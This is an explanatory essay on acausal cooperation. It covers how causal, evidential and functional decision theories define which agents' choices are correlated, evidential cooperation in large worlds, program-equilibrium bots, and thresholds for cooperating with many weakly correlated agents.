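# How Many Agents Have Decisions Correlated with Yours: The Set of Possible Partners in Acausal Cooperation

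## Correlated decisions and cooperation without contact

In decision theory, two agents' choices are correlated when one choice is evidence about the other, even if neither agent can affect or communicate with the other. Under some theories of rational choice, an agent should take such evidence into account, which gives self-interested agents who will never meet a reason to cooperate. How far this cooperation could extend depends on which agents' choices are correlated with yours and how many such agents there are, and neither question has an agreed answer.

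### Copies, near-copies and strangers

The usual starting point is a prisoner's dilemma played once against a perfect copy. In the version in *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017), an agent and her psychological twin sit in separate rooms, and each must either cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each receives $1,000,000. If both defect, each receives $1,000. If only one defects, the defector receives $1,001,000 and the cooperator receives nothing. Both players know that they reason in the same way, from the same considerations.

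Defecting pays $1,000 more whatever the twin does, so game theorists call it the dominant choice. But the twins will choose the same way, so they will either both cooperate and get $1,000,000 each or both defect and get $1,000 each. The main decision theories disagree about which of these facts should guide the agent.

According to causal decision theory (CDT), she should choose the act with the best expected causal effects. She cannot affect her twin's choice, so she treats it as settled and takes the extra $1,000. Her twin reasons the same way, and each leaves with $1,000.

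Under evidential decision theory (EDT), she chooses the act with the highest expected value conditional on her doing it. Her cooperating would be evidence that her twin cooperates too, so she cooperates.

Yudkowsky and Soares's functional decision theory (FDT) treats her decision procedure (the way she gets from beliefs and values to a choice) as a mathematical function. Under FDT, she chooses as if she were setting that function's output everywhere it is computed. Her twin computes the same function, so she compares both cooperating with both defecting, and cooperates. Two working calculators likewise give the same answer to a sum, even if humans built one and aliens on the far side of the universe built the other. EDT and FDT count different links between choices in other problems, but the same ones in this one.

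The case for defecting has many supporters. Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, argued that each prisoner faces a version of Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor has put a million dollars in a closed box if and only if she foresaw that you would leave a visible thousand untouched. Lewis would take the thousand. He would also defect against a partner, however certain he was that they would decide alike, because his choice can't affect whether he gets the million and defecting adds a thousand. Oesterheld (2017), in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, cites a survey of professional philosophers in which about 30% favoured taking both boxes and about 20% favoured taking only the closed one. Oesterheld rejects causal decision theory but concedes that no experiment could settle the dispute. If he cooperates with his copy and collects the money,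 a causal decision theorist will reply that the copy would have cooperated anyway and that defecting would have paid more.

*Ensuring Two Bird Deaths With One Throw* (Leslie 1991) illustrates the opposing intuition with a thought experiment. A traveller in a perfectly symmetrical, deterministic universe walks up to what looks like a mirror and touches his double, who lives in the other half of the universe. He cannot cause the double to throw a stone, but if he throws one himself, the double will throw one too and a bird will die on the other side. Leslie calls this "quasi-causation" and thinks it is as good as causation for getting things done. He argues that the dominance argument wrongly treats the two choices as disconnected. If an actor were trying to copy your every move, a table of the four outcomes would still make defecting look better in every column, but it would be foolish to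 follow the table. The actor's case involves ordinary causation, so a defender of Lewis can accept this point and deny that it applies to the double. The disagreement is then about whether making something certain without causing it is a reason to act.

Exact copies don't exist in ordinary life, so the next case is the near-copy, who differs from you only in ways that hardly affect the reasoning. Oesterheld's examples are a copy who has forgotten some childhood memory, one who is better at basketball, and one who reads the instructions in a different font. *Cooperating with aliens and distant AGIs* (Nguyen and Aldred, 2024) extends the series to less similar agents: a copy in shoes of another colour, a copy made a day ago, a copy made a year ago, an identical twin with a slightly different upbringing, a random human, a random intelligent animal from anywhere in the universe, and finally a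 random intelligent being, including artificial ones. The correlation weakens along the series, and much of the dispute in the literature is about where it becomes negligible.

The strength of correlation, d, is the probability that the other agent cooperates given that you cooperate, minus the probability that it cooperates given that you defect. It is 1 for an exact copy and 0 for an agent whose choice is independent of yours. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) gives an example of two players whose decisions match 80% of the time. If a match is equally likely whether you cooperate or defect, d is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. In the million-dollar game, cooperating is then worth $800,000 on average and defecting $201,000.

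In that game, a stranger may be a good enough replica of you. Lewis remarked that the most readily available replica of him is simply another person in the same predicament, and he calculated how poor a replica can be before the problem disappears. With a thousand dollars set against a million, cooperating has the higher expected value once the average chance of a match exceeds 50.05%, or equivalently once d exceeds 0.001. Lewis was marking the point above which two conceptions of rationality lead to different choices, and he defected whether d was above or below it. Leslie took the same point about replicas as a reason to cooperate with ordinary people. But the threshold is this low largely because the stakes are so unequal. In a game Nguyen and Aldred use, you can either take $1 or give the other player $2, and d must exceed one half, so a stranger who is similar enough to you for Lewis's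 game may be far too different for this one.

### The donation game

The argument becomes stronger with more players. Hofstadter (1983), in *Dilemmas for Superrational Thinkers, Leading Up to a Luring Lottery*, introduced the term "superrationality" for cooperating because similar reasoners will reach the same conclusion as you. (The "super" is meant as in "superorganism" and doesn't refer to unusual cleverness.) In Oesterheld's simplified version of Hofstadter's game, twenty people receive the same letter and must answer C or D without talking to one another. Sending C adds $2 to the payoff of each of the other nineteen players, while sending D adds $5 to the sender's own. Each player cares only about her own payoff.

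If k of the others send C, a player earns 2k dollars by sending C and 2k + 5 by sending D. The extreme cases are these:

| Your answer | All 19 others send C | All 19 others send D |
|---|---|---|
| C | $38 | $0 |
| D | $43 | $5 |

D pays $5 more than C in both columns. But if all twenty are copies of one another, the only possible payoffs are $38 and $5, and the players do best by all sending C.

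The letter can link the players by stating either that they think alike about odd problems of this sort or that they are all rational. Hofstadter's idea in the second case was that a rational answer exists and everyone who reasons properly will reach it, just as schoolchildren work out 507 divided by 13 rather than choosing the answer. Oesterheld prefers to argue from similarity because, outside a thought experiment, no one certifies that people are rational. Another reason to argue from similarity is that a causal decision theorist can agree that rational players will all give the same answer but hold that the answer is D, which most of Hofstadter's early respondents chose.

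Oesterheld imagines a participant called Dennis who tries to exempt himself by deciding that the rational policy is to cooperate unless your name is Dennis. His reasons for the exception are self-serving, and the other participants have the same kind of reasons to exempt themselves. So if his reasoning is evidence of anything, it is evidence that another participant, Dana, is making the same exception for people called Dana.

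Knowledge of the others can also destroy the correlation. In another of Oesterheld's cases, you are about to post your C when a postal worker whose predictions are almost always accurate tells you that eighteen of the other nineteen will defect. You now learn almost nothing about their choices from your own. The case for C no longer holds, unless you keep to the policy you would have chosen before hearing the forecast. People on Earth are often in roughly this position because they know a good deal about one another's habits and psychology. Oesterheld therefore thinks that superrationality has few practical implications among them, and he looks instead to agents about whom we know almost nothing.

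### From the donation game to distant worlds

Oesterheld proposed that agents in distant parts of a very large universe, or of a multiverse, are playing something like the donation game. He called the idea multiverse-wide superrationality, but its current name is evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL), according to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Overview* (2017) of work on the subject.

In his example, you care only about reducing suffering, and little suffering is left where you live. You can do 1 more unit of good by your own values, or 100 units by the values of agents elsewhere who also value art, science and happy lives. Elsewhere, an agent who cares about art and interesting things has nearly run out of ways to make her world more interesting, but many creatures in it suffer and she could help them with little effort. Neither of you will ever learn that the other exists. But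 if she reasons as you do, she is more likely to help values like yours if you help values like hers, and both of you then achieve more of what you value.

CDT generally does not support cooperation without contact. A CDT agent who learns that someone will copy her tonight, and that the copies will play the donation game tomorrow, has a causal reason to commit today to cooperating, because her commitment will affect what the copies do. Agents on a distant planet do not descend from her future self, and nothing she resolves can affect them. Oesterheld allows a partial exception for the branching worlds of quantum mechanics. Otherwise ECL needs a theory such as EDT or FDT, and he stays neutral between them.

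People often call ECL a kind of acausal trade, which is correct in the broad sense of cooperation without causal contact. In the narrow sense, acausal trade works by a different mechanism, in which each agent models or predicts the other and cooperates because it expects the other to cooperate in return. According to the reference entry on the forum LessWrong, such agents need not be similar at all. They do need great predictive ability, for example from reading each other's source code, and they have to escape a regress in which A must work out what B will do, which depends on what A will do, and so on. Suitably written programs can sometimes provably escape this regress. Because of these requirements, discussion of this kind of trade has centred on superintelligent AI systems.

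ECL does not need this modelling. Lukas Gloor, in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Commenting on MSR, Part 1*, explains that your own decision already serves as the prediction for everyone who reasons as you do in the relevant respects. He adds that ECL must therefore assume that one decision can stand in for a whole range of agents who reason alike but want different things, which he calls "far from a trivial assumption". The two mechanisms also allow different partners. Trade in the narrow sense is open to any agent that you can predict and that can predict you, however alien its reasoning, while cooperation from similarity is open only to the correlated set, meaning all the agents whose choices on the matter at hand are correlated with yours to any degree.

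### How large the world might be

ECL also needs a world with very many agents in it. Physics offers several routes to one, and a single route would do.

The least exotic possibility is that space is infinite. Oesterheld quotes the cosmologist Max Tegmark, who in 2003 called the infinite model the simplest and most popular one. Observations are compatible with this model but cannot establish it, because a large enough finite space would look the same from here. Nguyen and Aldred point out that even a finite universe would be many times larger than the part we can observe. However, estimates of how rare intelligent life is vary so widely that a finite universe might hold too few agents for ECL to matter.

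According to the theory of eternal inflation, the rapid expansion of the early universe never stops everywhere at once and keeps producing separate "bubble" universes, many with different physical constants. The theory is popular among cosmologists, but the support for it is indirect because we cannot observe the other bubbles.

In the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, every possible outcome of a quantum event happens on some branch of reality. Physicists disagree about this interpretation, and the polls Oesterheld cites, which he describes as tentative, put support for it between 10% and 50%.

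Oesterheld, like Nguyen and Aldred, concludes that even someone who doubts all three should give the large-world case extra weight, because a choice has many more counterparts in a large world and so has a larger total effect. This argument works for people who care about total welfare. For those who care about average welfare, Oesterheld thinks the small-world case may deserve the extra weight, since one agent moves the average more in a small world. An infinite world raises another difficulty, because if it already contains infinite value, no act seems to add any. Gloor regards this as a problem for every moral view that adds up value across individuals, and not as a special threat to ECL.

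If the premise holds, a weak correlation with each of a very large number of agents may matter more than a strong correlation with a few. A large enough world would also almost certainly contain some agents who reason very much like you but have quite different aims.

An infinite universe could be full of agents whose choices are independent of yours, so it remains open how many of its inhabitants belong to the correlated set. Oesterheld gives the example of a donation game against nineteen people who make fun of superrationality whenever they can. If you send C for superrational reasons, you learn nothing about what they will send. Whether agents are correlated with you at all is a separate question from how strongly they are correlated. On the second question, Gloor, who is sympathetic to ECL, thinks it may be extremely rare for two humans to be similar enough that they should cooperate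 on these grounds.

A partner is a correlated agent whose values differ from yours and whose cooperation can benefit your values. In the donation game, all correlated agents have different goals, because each player cares about a different bank account. But when goals concern the state of the world, a copy of you shares yours. Nguyen and Aldred make this point about many-worlds. If it is true, there would be a great many agents very similar to us, but most of them might already share our values, which would leave little to gain from cooperating. So a partner must reason much as you do but have different goals. The number of partners depends on how quickly correlation fades as agents become less alike, and on whether their values diverge before it is gone.

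## How decision theories decide which agents are correlated

Decision theories differ on which links between choices count. This partly determines how quickly correlation fades as agents become less alike, so a distant agent can be in your correlated set under one theory but not another.

### Causal decision theory and copies not yet made

A follower of CDT can accept that her twin's choice is correlated with hers, and may even be certain that they will decide alike. But she ignores this correlation when choosing, because she considers only what her act would cause. She therefore counts no one as an acausal partner, however similar they are to her. She is also a bad partner for others. Armstrong (2017), in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, remarks that it would be foolish to cooperate with a causal decision theorist in such cases, since she would not cooperate in return.

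Copies that do not exist yet are an exception, because a CDT agent who commits herself today can affect any copies made of her tonight. She could cover all such cases at once if, from some time t onwards, she acted in each situation as she would have committed at t to act. She would then often behave like a follower of EDT or FDT. But she values the commitment only for what it causes, so it covers only copies and predictions based on her after t, and not earlier copies or a stranger on a distant planet who reasons exactly as she does. Branches of a many-worlds universe that split off after t are also covered, which is why Oesterheld thinks a weaker form of ECL is open to causal decision theorists if the many-worlds interpretation is true.

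### Evidential decision theory and what you know

EDT defines correlation by conditional probability. Both probabilities that make up d, the strength of correlation, are also conditional on everything you know (K), and the other agent belongs to your set whenever d is not zero. Membership comes in degrees because d does. It is also relative to a person at a time, since someone with different information or prior beliefs may assign different probabilities to the same pair of choices.

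These probabilities are degrees of belief, and they can differ from observed frequencies. Oesterheld points out that if two similar agents made the same decision over and over, their record would show no correlation, because neither agent's behaviour varied. Yet seeing one of them cooperate for the first time should make you more confident that the other will. *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds*, a set of answers to objections that accompanies Nguyen and Aldred's explainer, quotes the philosopher Arif Ahmed making a similar point, that EDT depends on conditional credences rather than statistical correlations.

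Nobody has a general method for working out such credences. Oesterheld suspects there is no simple one, but he thinks people have good intuitions because they make such judgements every day. Suppose Anna hurts her right arm, bandages it with her left hand and calls a doctor. If Bob later hurts his left arm, you expect him to bandage his left arm, and you don't expect a doctor to visit Anna again. You predict Bob's actions from Anna's reason, which was to stop the bleeding, rather than from her particular movements.

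Oesterheld concludes from this that if you do something only for reason X, your doing it is no evidence about what agents who do not know or care about X do. So if the argument for ECL is your only reason to help other value systems, your helping is no evidence about agents who have never heard the argument or who make fun of it.

### Genes, lesions and twins

Critics of EDT have long objected that its test lets in too much. Their main examples are medical. In one that Oesterheld takes from Yudkowsky, about nine in ten people who chew gum die of throat abscesses before the age of 50, against about one in ten of those who don't. A second study then finds that most chewers carry a gene called CGTA, which gives people both a liking for gum and a susceptibility to abscesses. It also gives the death rates separately for people with and without the gene:

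| | Gene present | Gene absent |
|---|---|---|
| Chew gum | 89% die | 8% die |
| Don't chew | 99% die | 11% die |

Chewing gum lowers your risk whether or not you have the gene. But chewing also seems to be evidence that you have the gene, so a simple application of EDT compares a risk of about 89% if you chew with about 11% if you don't, and recommends giving up gum. That looks plainly irrational. Critics argue that if avoiding gum to get good news about your genes is irrational, so is cooperating to get good news about your twin.

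One reply is that the two correlations differ in kind. Your twin's choice matches yours because she reasons through the same procedure, so if it leads you to cooperate, it leads her to cooperate too. The gene influences your decision without doing any reasoning. Yudkowsky and Soares support the distinction with a test in which a CDT agent is offered two binding commitments. The first is to take only the closed box in Newcomb's problem, and it takes effect before the prediction is made. The second is to give up smoking in a world where smoking is harmless but a lesion causes both a love of smoking and cancer. The agent would accept only the first, because only the first improves her prospects. So even someone who reasons causally has grounds to treat predictors and lesions differently. This doesn't refute Lewis, who could agree about the commitments and still hold that an agent who never made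 one should take both boxes.

Defenders of EDT can also reply without dividing correlations into kinds. The gene presumably works by giving people a craving, or "tickle", for gum. You can notice the craving before you decide, and once you have taken it into account, chewing gives you no further evidence about your genes. The craving is then said to screen off the gene from the choice. The probability g that you carry the gene is therefore the same whether you chew or abstain. Your risk of death is 0.89g + 0.08(1 − g) if you chew and 0.99g + 0.11(1 − g) if you don't. Whatever the value of g, chewing lowers the risk by 3 to 10 percentage points, so EDT recommends chewing.

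Oesterheld adds that the people in the study had presumably not read it. If you apply EDT to the study and abstain as a result, your reasoning already explains why you abstained. Similarly, wet grass is no evidence of rain if you know that a sprinkler has been running.

This defence may screen off too much. Yudkowsky and Soares note that it can also yield a version of EDT that takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem. If you could observe, before acting, everything in your mind that bears on your twin's choice, you would learn nothing more about her from your act, and she would no longer be in your set. But you can notice a craving from the start, whereas the conclusion of a piece of reasoning isn't available until you have done the reasoning. That seems a good reason to screen off genes while keeping twins, though it would be weaker for an agent who could foresee her own conclusions. *Evidential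 Cooperation in Large Worlds* also concedes that the defence does not rescue EDT in a blackmail problem due to Levinstein and Soares.

### Functional decision theory and the near-copy

FDT and Yudkowsky's 2010 timeless decision theory both exclude genes from the set, and both have the agent cooperate with her twin and chew the gum. Yudkowsky and Soares call the link that matters "subjunctive dependence", which two physical systems have when they compute the same function. A lesion doesn't compute your decision function, but a predictor with an accurate model of you in effect computes it too. The set can therefore include agents very unlike you, provided that they represent your decision procedure well.

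Two agents can also compute the same function even if one of them sometimes makes mistakes. If one calculator displays 7336 for 6288 + 1048, you can be fairly sure that another will too, although a cosmic ray might have caused an error in one of them. Yudkowsky and Soares treat an imperfect predictor the same way, so her errors weaken her correlation with the agent she predicts but don't eliminate it.

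A near-copy may make no errors and still compute a slightly different function. *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds* says that FDT lacks a clear formalisation, so it is unclear whether or how the logical link extends from copies to near-copies. The paper tentatively suggests that proponents at least want FDT to recommend cooperating with a near-copy. But it also cites an argument by Sylvester Kollin that FDT may not support the broad cooperation they hope for, in which case they would need a new theory.

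The gap is especially awkward for ECL because a partner, by definition, has different goals. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a decision function as a set of rules that takes beliefs and goals and selects an action, and they say its output cannot vary on the same input. Even if a partner runs exactly your function, she runs it on a different input, so your output doesn't by itself determine hers. A defender of FDT could describe the shared function more abstractly, as the one that determines whether to help correlated agents with other values, but would then have to explain why that description is the right one. EDT avoids this difficulty because it requires only a credence, however rough, about what the partner will do.

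### How information shrinks the set

EDT's test depends on K, so learning more can remove agents from your set even if they haven't changed. In the donation game, the postal worker's forecast of eighteen defections removes all nineteen other players. They still think about strange problems just as you do, but you now expect about one other C whichever card you post. This means d has fallen almost to zero, and cooperating is worth about $2 and defecting about $7.

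In Oesterheld's story, the other players have also spoken to the postal worker. Each of them heard a similar forecast and saw that defecting paid more, and most of them defected, which helped to make the forecasts true. If the postal worker had instead told everyone that all the others were cooperating, each player would still have done better to defect, for $43 instead of $38. Either forecast is useful to any single player but harms the group. Oesterheld adapts a phrase of Paul Almond's to describe the situation: "lack of knowledge is evidential power".

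Knowledge can also make correlation one-way. *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds* considers distant superintelligences that already know everything about us, including what we do. Their choices cannot give them any new evidence about us. Our choices might still be evidence about theirs, since we know almost nothing about them. They would then be in our set of possible partners, but we would not be in theirs. So agents may need similar knowledge, as well as similar ways of reasoning, for the correlation to go both ways.

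Updatelessness may undo some of this. Oesterheld introduces it with a problem called counterfactual mugging. Omega, who is perfectly trustworthy and a perfect predictor, tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, Omega asks you for $100. If it lands heads, Omega gives you $10,000, but only if it predicts that you would have paid on tails. Suppose the coin lands tails. Paying now looks like a pure loss, but before the toss, a policy of paying had an expected value of 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950. An updateless agent follows the policy she would have chosen before the toss, so she pays.

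Such an agent still uses what she learns, since her policy can include throwing an apple away if it tastes foul. She acts as anyone else would in ordinary cases, but differently at the postal counter. Before the forecast, a policy of sending C whatever the postal worker says was evidence that the others had adopted the same policy. She calculates d from what she knew then, so her set again includes the players whom the forecast had removed.

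It is uncertain how many correlated agents updatelessness brings back. By Oesterheld's rule about reasons, a policy that you keep to for updateless reasons is evidence only about agents who would also keep to it for such reasons. An accurate forecast of eighteen defections suggests that few of the players are like that, and an updateless player who hears it gives up $5. She accepts this loss because the same policy does well if enough of the others share it. Oesterheld bases the argument for updatelessness on precommitment, since an agent who sees the problem coming would bind herself in advance. This argument most clearly covers information that she has yet to receive. Other arguments would extend updatelessness to agents who had never thought about precommitting, but he regards them as less well established. An agent who isn't updateless may have a reason to stop learning about other civilisations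 before she knows too much.

### Armstrong's linked decisions

So far we have treated correlation as something an agent discovers, but Armstrong treats it partly as something agents can adopt. He imagines a mystical "brand X" that compels whoever bears it to cooperate with every other bearer, however different they are otherwise. Bearers of brand X need not cooperate with bearers of brand Y, even if Y is otherwise identical to X. By CDT's standards, you clearly should not take the brand if someone offers it. But a common ancestor of you and the other agents would want all of you to take every such brand you could get.

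No such brands exist, but Armstrong thinks that agents who can precommit can get the same result. He defines a linking as a restriction on the joint decisions that two agents could reach. A linking is self-confirming if believing it leads both agents to make decisions that make it true. In the prisoner's dilemma, "We will decide alike" is self-confirming, because both agents will cooperate if they believe it. "We will decide differently" is not self-confirming, because an agent who believes it will defect, expecting the other to cooperate, and since both reason this way, they decide alike. An agent who follows Armstrong's anthropic decision theory accepts a self-confirming linking with any agent who would do the same.

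His worked example uses the Sleeping Beauty problem. Beauty wakes once if a coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails, with no memory of an earlier waking. Each time, she can buy a coupon that pays £1 if the coin landed tails. Suppose her winnings from every waking go towards the same cause. If she buys at price x at each of these identical wakings, the cause gains 2(1 − x) on tails and loses x on heads. The average gain is 1 − 3x/2, so she should buy at any price below £2/3.

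Now suppose each waking has an independent 50% chance of valuing the coupon at 5 pence more than its face value, perhaps because she likes the colour. A linking on which they decide alike is still self-confirming for prices below £2/3 and for prices more than 5 pence above it. Between those prices it fails, because if both assumed that they would decide alike, one who liked the colour would buy and one who didn't would refuse. Two agents can thus be linked at one price and unlinked at another, so whether they are correlated depends on which decision they face.

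Armstrong's theory allows agents who are not copies to cooperate, whereas FDT leaves unclear whether they can. But both agents must accept the same linking, and there may be more than one to choose from. Armstrong observes that CDT itself amounts to accepting a self-confirming linking, in which the other agent will act as if the two decisions were independent. He doesn't claim that his theory is correct for a rational agent. It still needs an agreed method for dividing the gains between unlike agents, and he leaves aside linkings that are likely but not certain, which are presumably the only kind that agents in distant worlds could have.

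### Programs that read each other's code

Agents who can inspect one another need fewer assumptions about how similar they are. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) studies computer programs that play the game once, each with access to the other's source code. Game theorists call a pair of programs a program equilibrium if neither player could do better by submitting a different program.

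The oldest cooperative solution, which Barasz and colleagues call CliqueBot, is a program that cooperates if and only if its opponent's code is identical to its own. It never cooperates with a defector, but it has very few possible partners. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, notes that it defects even against a copy with one irrelevant change, such as an added comment. Having each program simulate the other is no better, because the two would simulate each other forever.

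Barasz and colleagues avoid the regress with a program called FairBot, which cooperates if and only if it finds a proof, in ordinary arithmetic, that its opponent will cooperate with it. Two FairBots cooperate with each other, which follows from a result in logic called Löb's theorem. By this theorem, a formal system that can prove "if there is a proof of S, then S is true" can also prove S itself. Let S be the statement that both FairBots cooperate. If there is a proof of S, each FairBot will find that the other cooperates and will cooperate too, so S will be true. The system can prove this from the programs' code, so by Löb's theorem it can prove S. Both programs find the proof and cooperate. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) repeats the proof to show that a pair of FairBots is an equilibrium.

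FairBot also cooperates with CooperateBot, a program that cooperates with everyone, and so passes up a free gain. A modified version called PrudentBot cooperates only if it can also prove, in a slightly stronger system, that its opponent would defect against DefectBot, which always defects. The programs treat various opponents as follows:

| Program | Exact duplicate | Same program, written differently | CooperateBot | DefectBot |
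|---|---|---|---|---|
| CliqueBot | Cooperates | Defects | Defects | Defects |
| FairBot | Cooperates | Cooperates | Cooperates | Defects |
| PrudentBot | Cooperates | Cooperates | Defects | Defects |

FairBot and PrudentBot also cooperate with each other. For readers who feel sorry for CooperateBot, Barasz and colleagues give the example of a person with a cold. The virus could mutate and put her in hospital, where it would have a small chance of causing an outbreak. It almost certainly won't, but she has no obligation to help it spread in return by going into town to infect her friends.

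FairBot and PrudentBot decide whether to cooperate based on what they can prove about an opponent's behavior, regardless of how it reasons, so the set of agents they cooperate with is quite different from one based on similarity. The need for proof also limits this set. For any program of this family that defects against DefectBot, there is a sufficiently slow-moving variant of FairBot with which it fails to reach mutual cooperation. The players who submit the programs can accept CDT, because a player's choice of code causes the other program to respond. Barasz and colleagues stress that the setup is artificial, since it requires a perfectly reliable exchange of source code and possibly an unmanageable amount of computation. They do not think that it applies directly to human beings.

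### Agents that see only how similar they are

Oesterheld and colleagues (2022), in *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium*, ask how much of this still holds if the agents see only a single number that measures how differently they approach the decision. In their main example, a player who cooperates gives the other player 3, and a player who defects gives herself 1. Each player submits a threshold, and her agent cooperates if the reported difference is at most that threshold. The reported difference is the gap between the two thresholds plus a random error between 0 and 1.

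If both players submit a threshold of 1, both agents always cooperate. If one player lowers her threshold by a small amount, e, her agent observes a gap of e and has a stricter threshold, so it defects with probability 2e, which raises her payoff by 2e. But the other agent also observes the gap and defects with probability e, which lowers her payoff by 3e. She loses overall, so mutual cooperation is an equilibrium. The other agent's probability of defecting rises half as much as her agent's, and that one half plays the same role as d.

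Oesterheld and colleagues prove that a single number, if it suitably measures how different the players are, can support every cooperative outcome that full access to each other's code can. In symmetric games of this additive kind, and under some natural conditions on the measure, the best equilibrium also gives both players the same payoff. They then trained neural networks on a more complex version of the game. Networks that started from random settings ended in mutual defection in nearly all of 26 runs. When the researchers first trained the networks to cooperate with copies and defect against random opponents, 26 of 28 runs reached partial cooperation.

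A set defined in this way depends on similarity that the agents observe and respond to. A player who changes her policy changes the observed similarity, which changes the other agent's behaviour, so her reasons for cooperating are ordinary causal ones. Agents in distant worlds cannot observe how similar they are to each other. They have to infer it from their own reasoning, and a change in one agent's policy has no effect that another can observe.

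*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde et al., 2026) offers a definition closer to that situation. In its "b-similarity equilibrium", a player who considers changing her strategy assumes that the other will make the same change with probability b. At b = 0 this is the standard Nash equilibrium, in which each player takes the other's strategy as fixed. At b = 1 the players are exact copies and must choose the best shared strategy. In the game with payoffs of 3 and 1, a player who switches from cooperation to defection gains 1 and loses 3b on average, so mutual cooperation is an equilibrium once b reaches one third. Above one third, mutual defection is no longer an equilibrium. When agents only observe their similarity, mutual defection always remains possible, since both players can submit thresholds of zero.

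Kundu and colleagues also told nine language models how similar they were to their opponent in a prisoner's dilemma, on a scale from 0% to 100%. Six always defected at 0%, reached full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%, and always cooperated at 100%. One defected at every level, and its written reasoning tended to follow CDT. Models that took the score as the chance that the opponent makes the same choice still had to decide what the opponent does otherwise. Most often they assumed that it defects, and occasionally that it makes the opposite choice. With a score of 80%, d is 0.8 on the first assumption and 0.6 on the second.

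## How the size of the set and the strength of correlation enter a choice

To decide whether to cooperate, you need to know d, how much you would lose by cooperating, how much others would gain, and whose values the other correlated agents would serve. One short formula is enough for two agents, but when there are many, how much their number matters depends mostly on who benefits from each act.

### The threshold for two agents

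Oesterheld considers two agents who each choose between keeping a benefit worth b_u and giving the other a benefit worth b_other. If you cooperate, you receive b_other with probability P(C | C), which is the probability that the other agent cooperates given that you do. If you defect, you keep b_u for certain and still receive b_other with probability P(C | D). So cooperating has the higher expected value when

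P(C | C) × b_other > P(C | D) × b_other + b_u.

The difference between the two probabilities is d, so this simplifies to

b_other > b_u / d.

With perfect correlation, helping is worthwhile whenever the other agent gains more from your help than you lose by giving it. If each agent is 80% likely to do whatever the other does, d is 0.6 and b_other must exceed 5/3 times b_u. The earlier thresholds of 0.001 for the million-dollar game and one half for the game with $1 and $2 follow from the same formula.

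The formula assumes that benefits add up, so the value to you of another agent's help doesn't depend on what you do. This is often false on Earth, where people's actions interact. Oesterheld thinks the assumption is more natural for agents in distant worlds, who cannot interfere with each other, but he finds exceptions even there. For example, someone might want at least one proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous mathematical conjecture, to exist somewhere in the multiverse. A second proof would be worth nothing to her, so the value to her of your working on one depends on whether anyone else is doing so.

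### Adding more agents

Oesterheld also has a model with n agents whose decisions are perfectly correlated and whose goals neither help nor hinder one another. Each can produce b_u for her own values, or b_other for each of k members of the group picked at random. If everyone cooperates, there are n acts of helping, and each reaches you with probability k/n. You can then expect n × (k/n) × b_other, which is k × b_other. If everyone defects, you get b_u. You should therefore cooperate when

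k × b_other > b_u.

The size of the group, n, cancels out because a larger group contains more agents who might help you, but each is less likely to pick you. With k = 1, agents in a group of ten face the same test as agents in a group of ten billion, which is whether the help is worth more to the recipient than to the giver. Oesterheld infers that your own values have no priority over other members' values. The number of defectors outside the group doesn't matter either, but only because they receive none of the help.

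In other situations the number of agents matters a great deal, as three examples show. The first uses Oesterheld's donation game, but the calculation is not his. The other two do not come from him, and their numbers are only illustrative.

In the donation game with twenty players, sending C costs you $5 and gives $2 to each of the other 19. It also raises the expected number of other players who send C by 19 × d, and you receive $2 from each of them. You should send C if 19 × d × 2 > 5, which means d must exceed about 0.13. With a billion other players, d need only exceed 0.0000000025. The threshold falls because each added player is another possible source of help to you. Each added player also receives help from everyone else, so the total benefit of one C rises from $38 to $2 billion.

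Oesterheld argues that the benefit from many weak correlations usually doesn't depend on an unlikely event, even though calculating it involves multiplying a tiny probability by a huge number. This distinguishes it from Pascal's mugging, a puzzle in which a stranger promises you a reward so enormous that it seems to justify paying him, although he is almost certainly lying. If a box contains a million balls and each has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of being blue, you can be confident that it contains quite a few blue ones. Similarly, a billion agents with d = 0.01 would very probably include millions more cooperators if you cooperated, provided that their decisions are mostly independent of one another.

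That condition may fail. A d of 0.01 could instead reflect a 1% chance that all billion agents decide exactly as you do and a 99% chance that none of them is correlated with you. The expected number of extra cooperators is the same, but your cooperating then has only a 1% chance of adding any.

In the second example, each cooperator helps only one agent, picked at random from a population that includes N agents besides you. A share f of those N agents is correlated with you to degree d, and the rest are not correlated with you. Your cooperating raises the expected number of other cooperators by f × d × N, but each of them picks you with a probability of only 1/N. N cancels, and cooperating is better if

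f × d × b_other > b_u.

If half the population is correlated with you at d = 0.2, b_other must exceed 10 b_u, whether the population is a million or a trillion. Oesterheld says that it doesn't matter if you also benefit many free riders, which is true if helping them takes nothing from anyone else, as in the donation game. But when help goes to one agent at a time, help given to a free rider can't go to a correlated agent. If only one agent in 10,000 were correlated with you, at d = 0.01, b_other would have to exceed 1,000,000 b_u.

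The third example is closer to ECL, where goals concern the state of the world and many agents can share them. An act that serves a value system then counts in full for everyone who holds it, wherever they live. Suppose a billion other agents share your values and are correlated with you at d = 0.1, while a billion have different values and are correlated with you at d = 0.001. Each can produce b_u for her own values or b_other for the other group's. Compared with defecting, your cooperating has these expected effects:

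| | Expected extra cooperators | Effect on your values |
|---|---|---|
| You | 1 | −1 × b_u |
| Agents with your values | 100 million | −100 million × b_u |
| Agents with other values | 1 million | +1 million × b_other |

Cooperating is better only if b_other exceeds about 100 b_u. This threshold would hardly change if both groups were a thousand times larger or both correlations ten times weaker, because with groups of equal size it depends on the ratio of the two correlations, 0.1 to 0.001.

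Agents who share your values therefore raise the b_other needed to justify cooperation, because when you cooperate, many of them do too and stop serving the goals you share. Without these agents, b_other would only need to exceed a millionth of b_u. So even very many correlated agents are not enough to support ECL if correlation is much stronger within a value system than between value systems.

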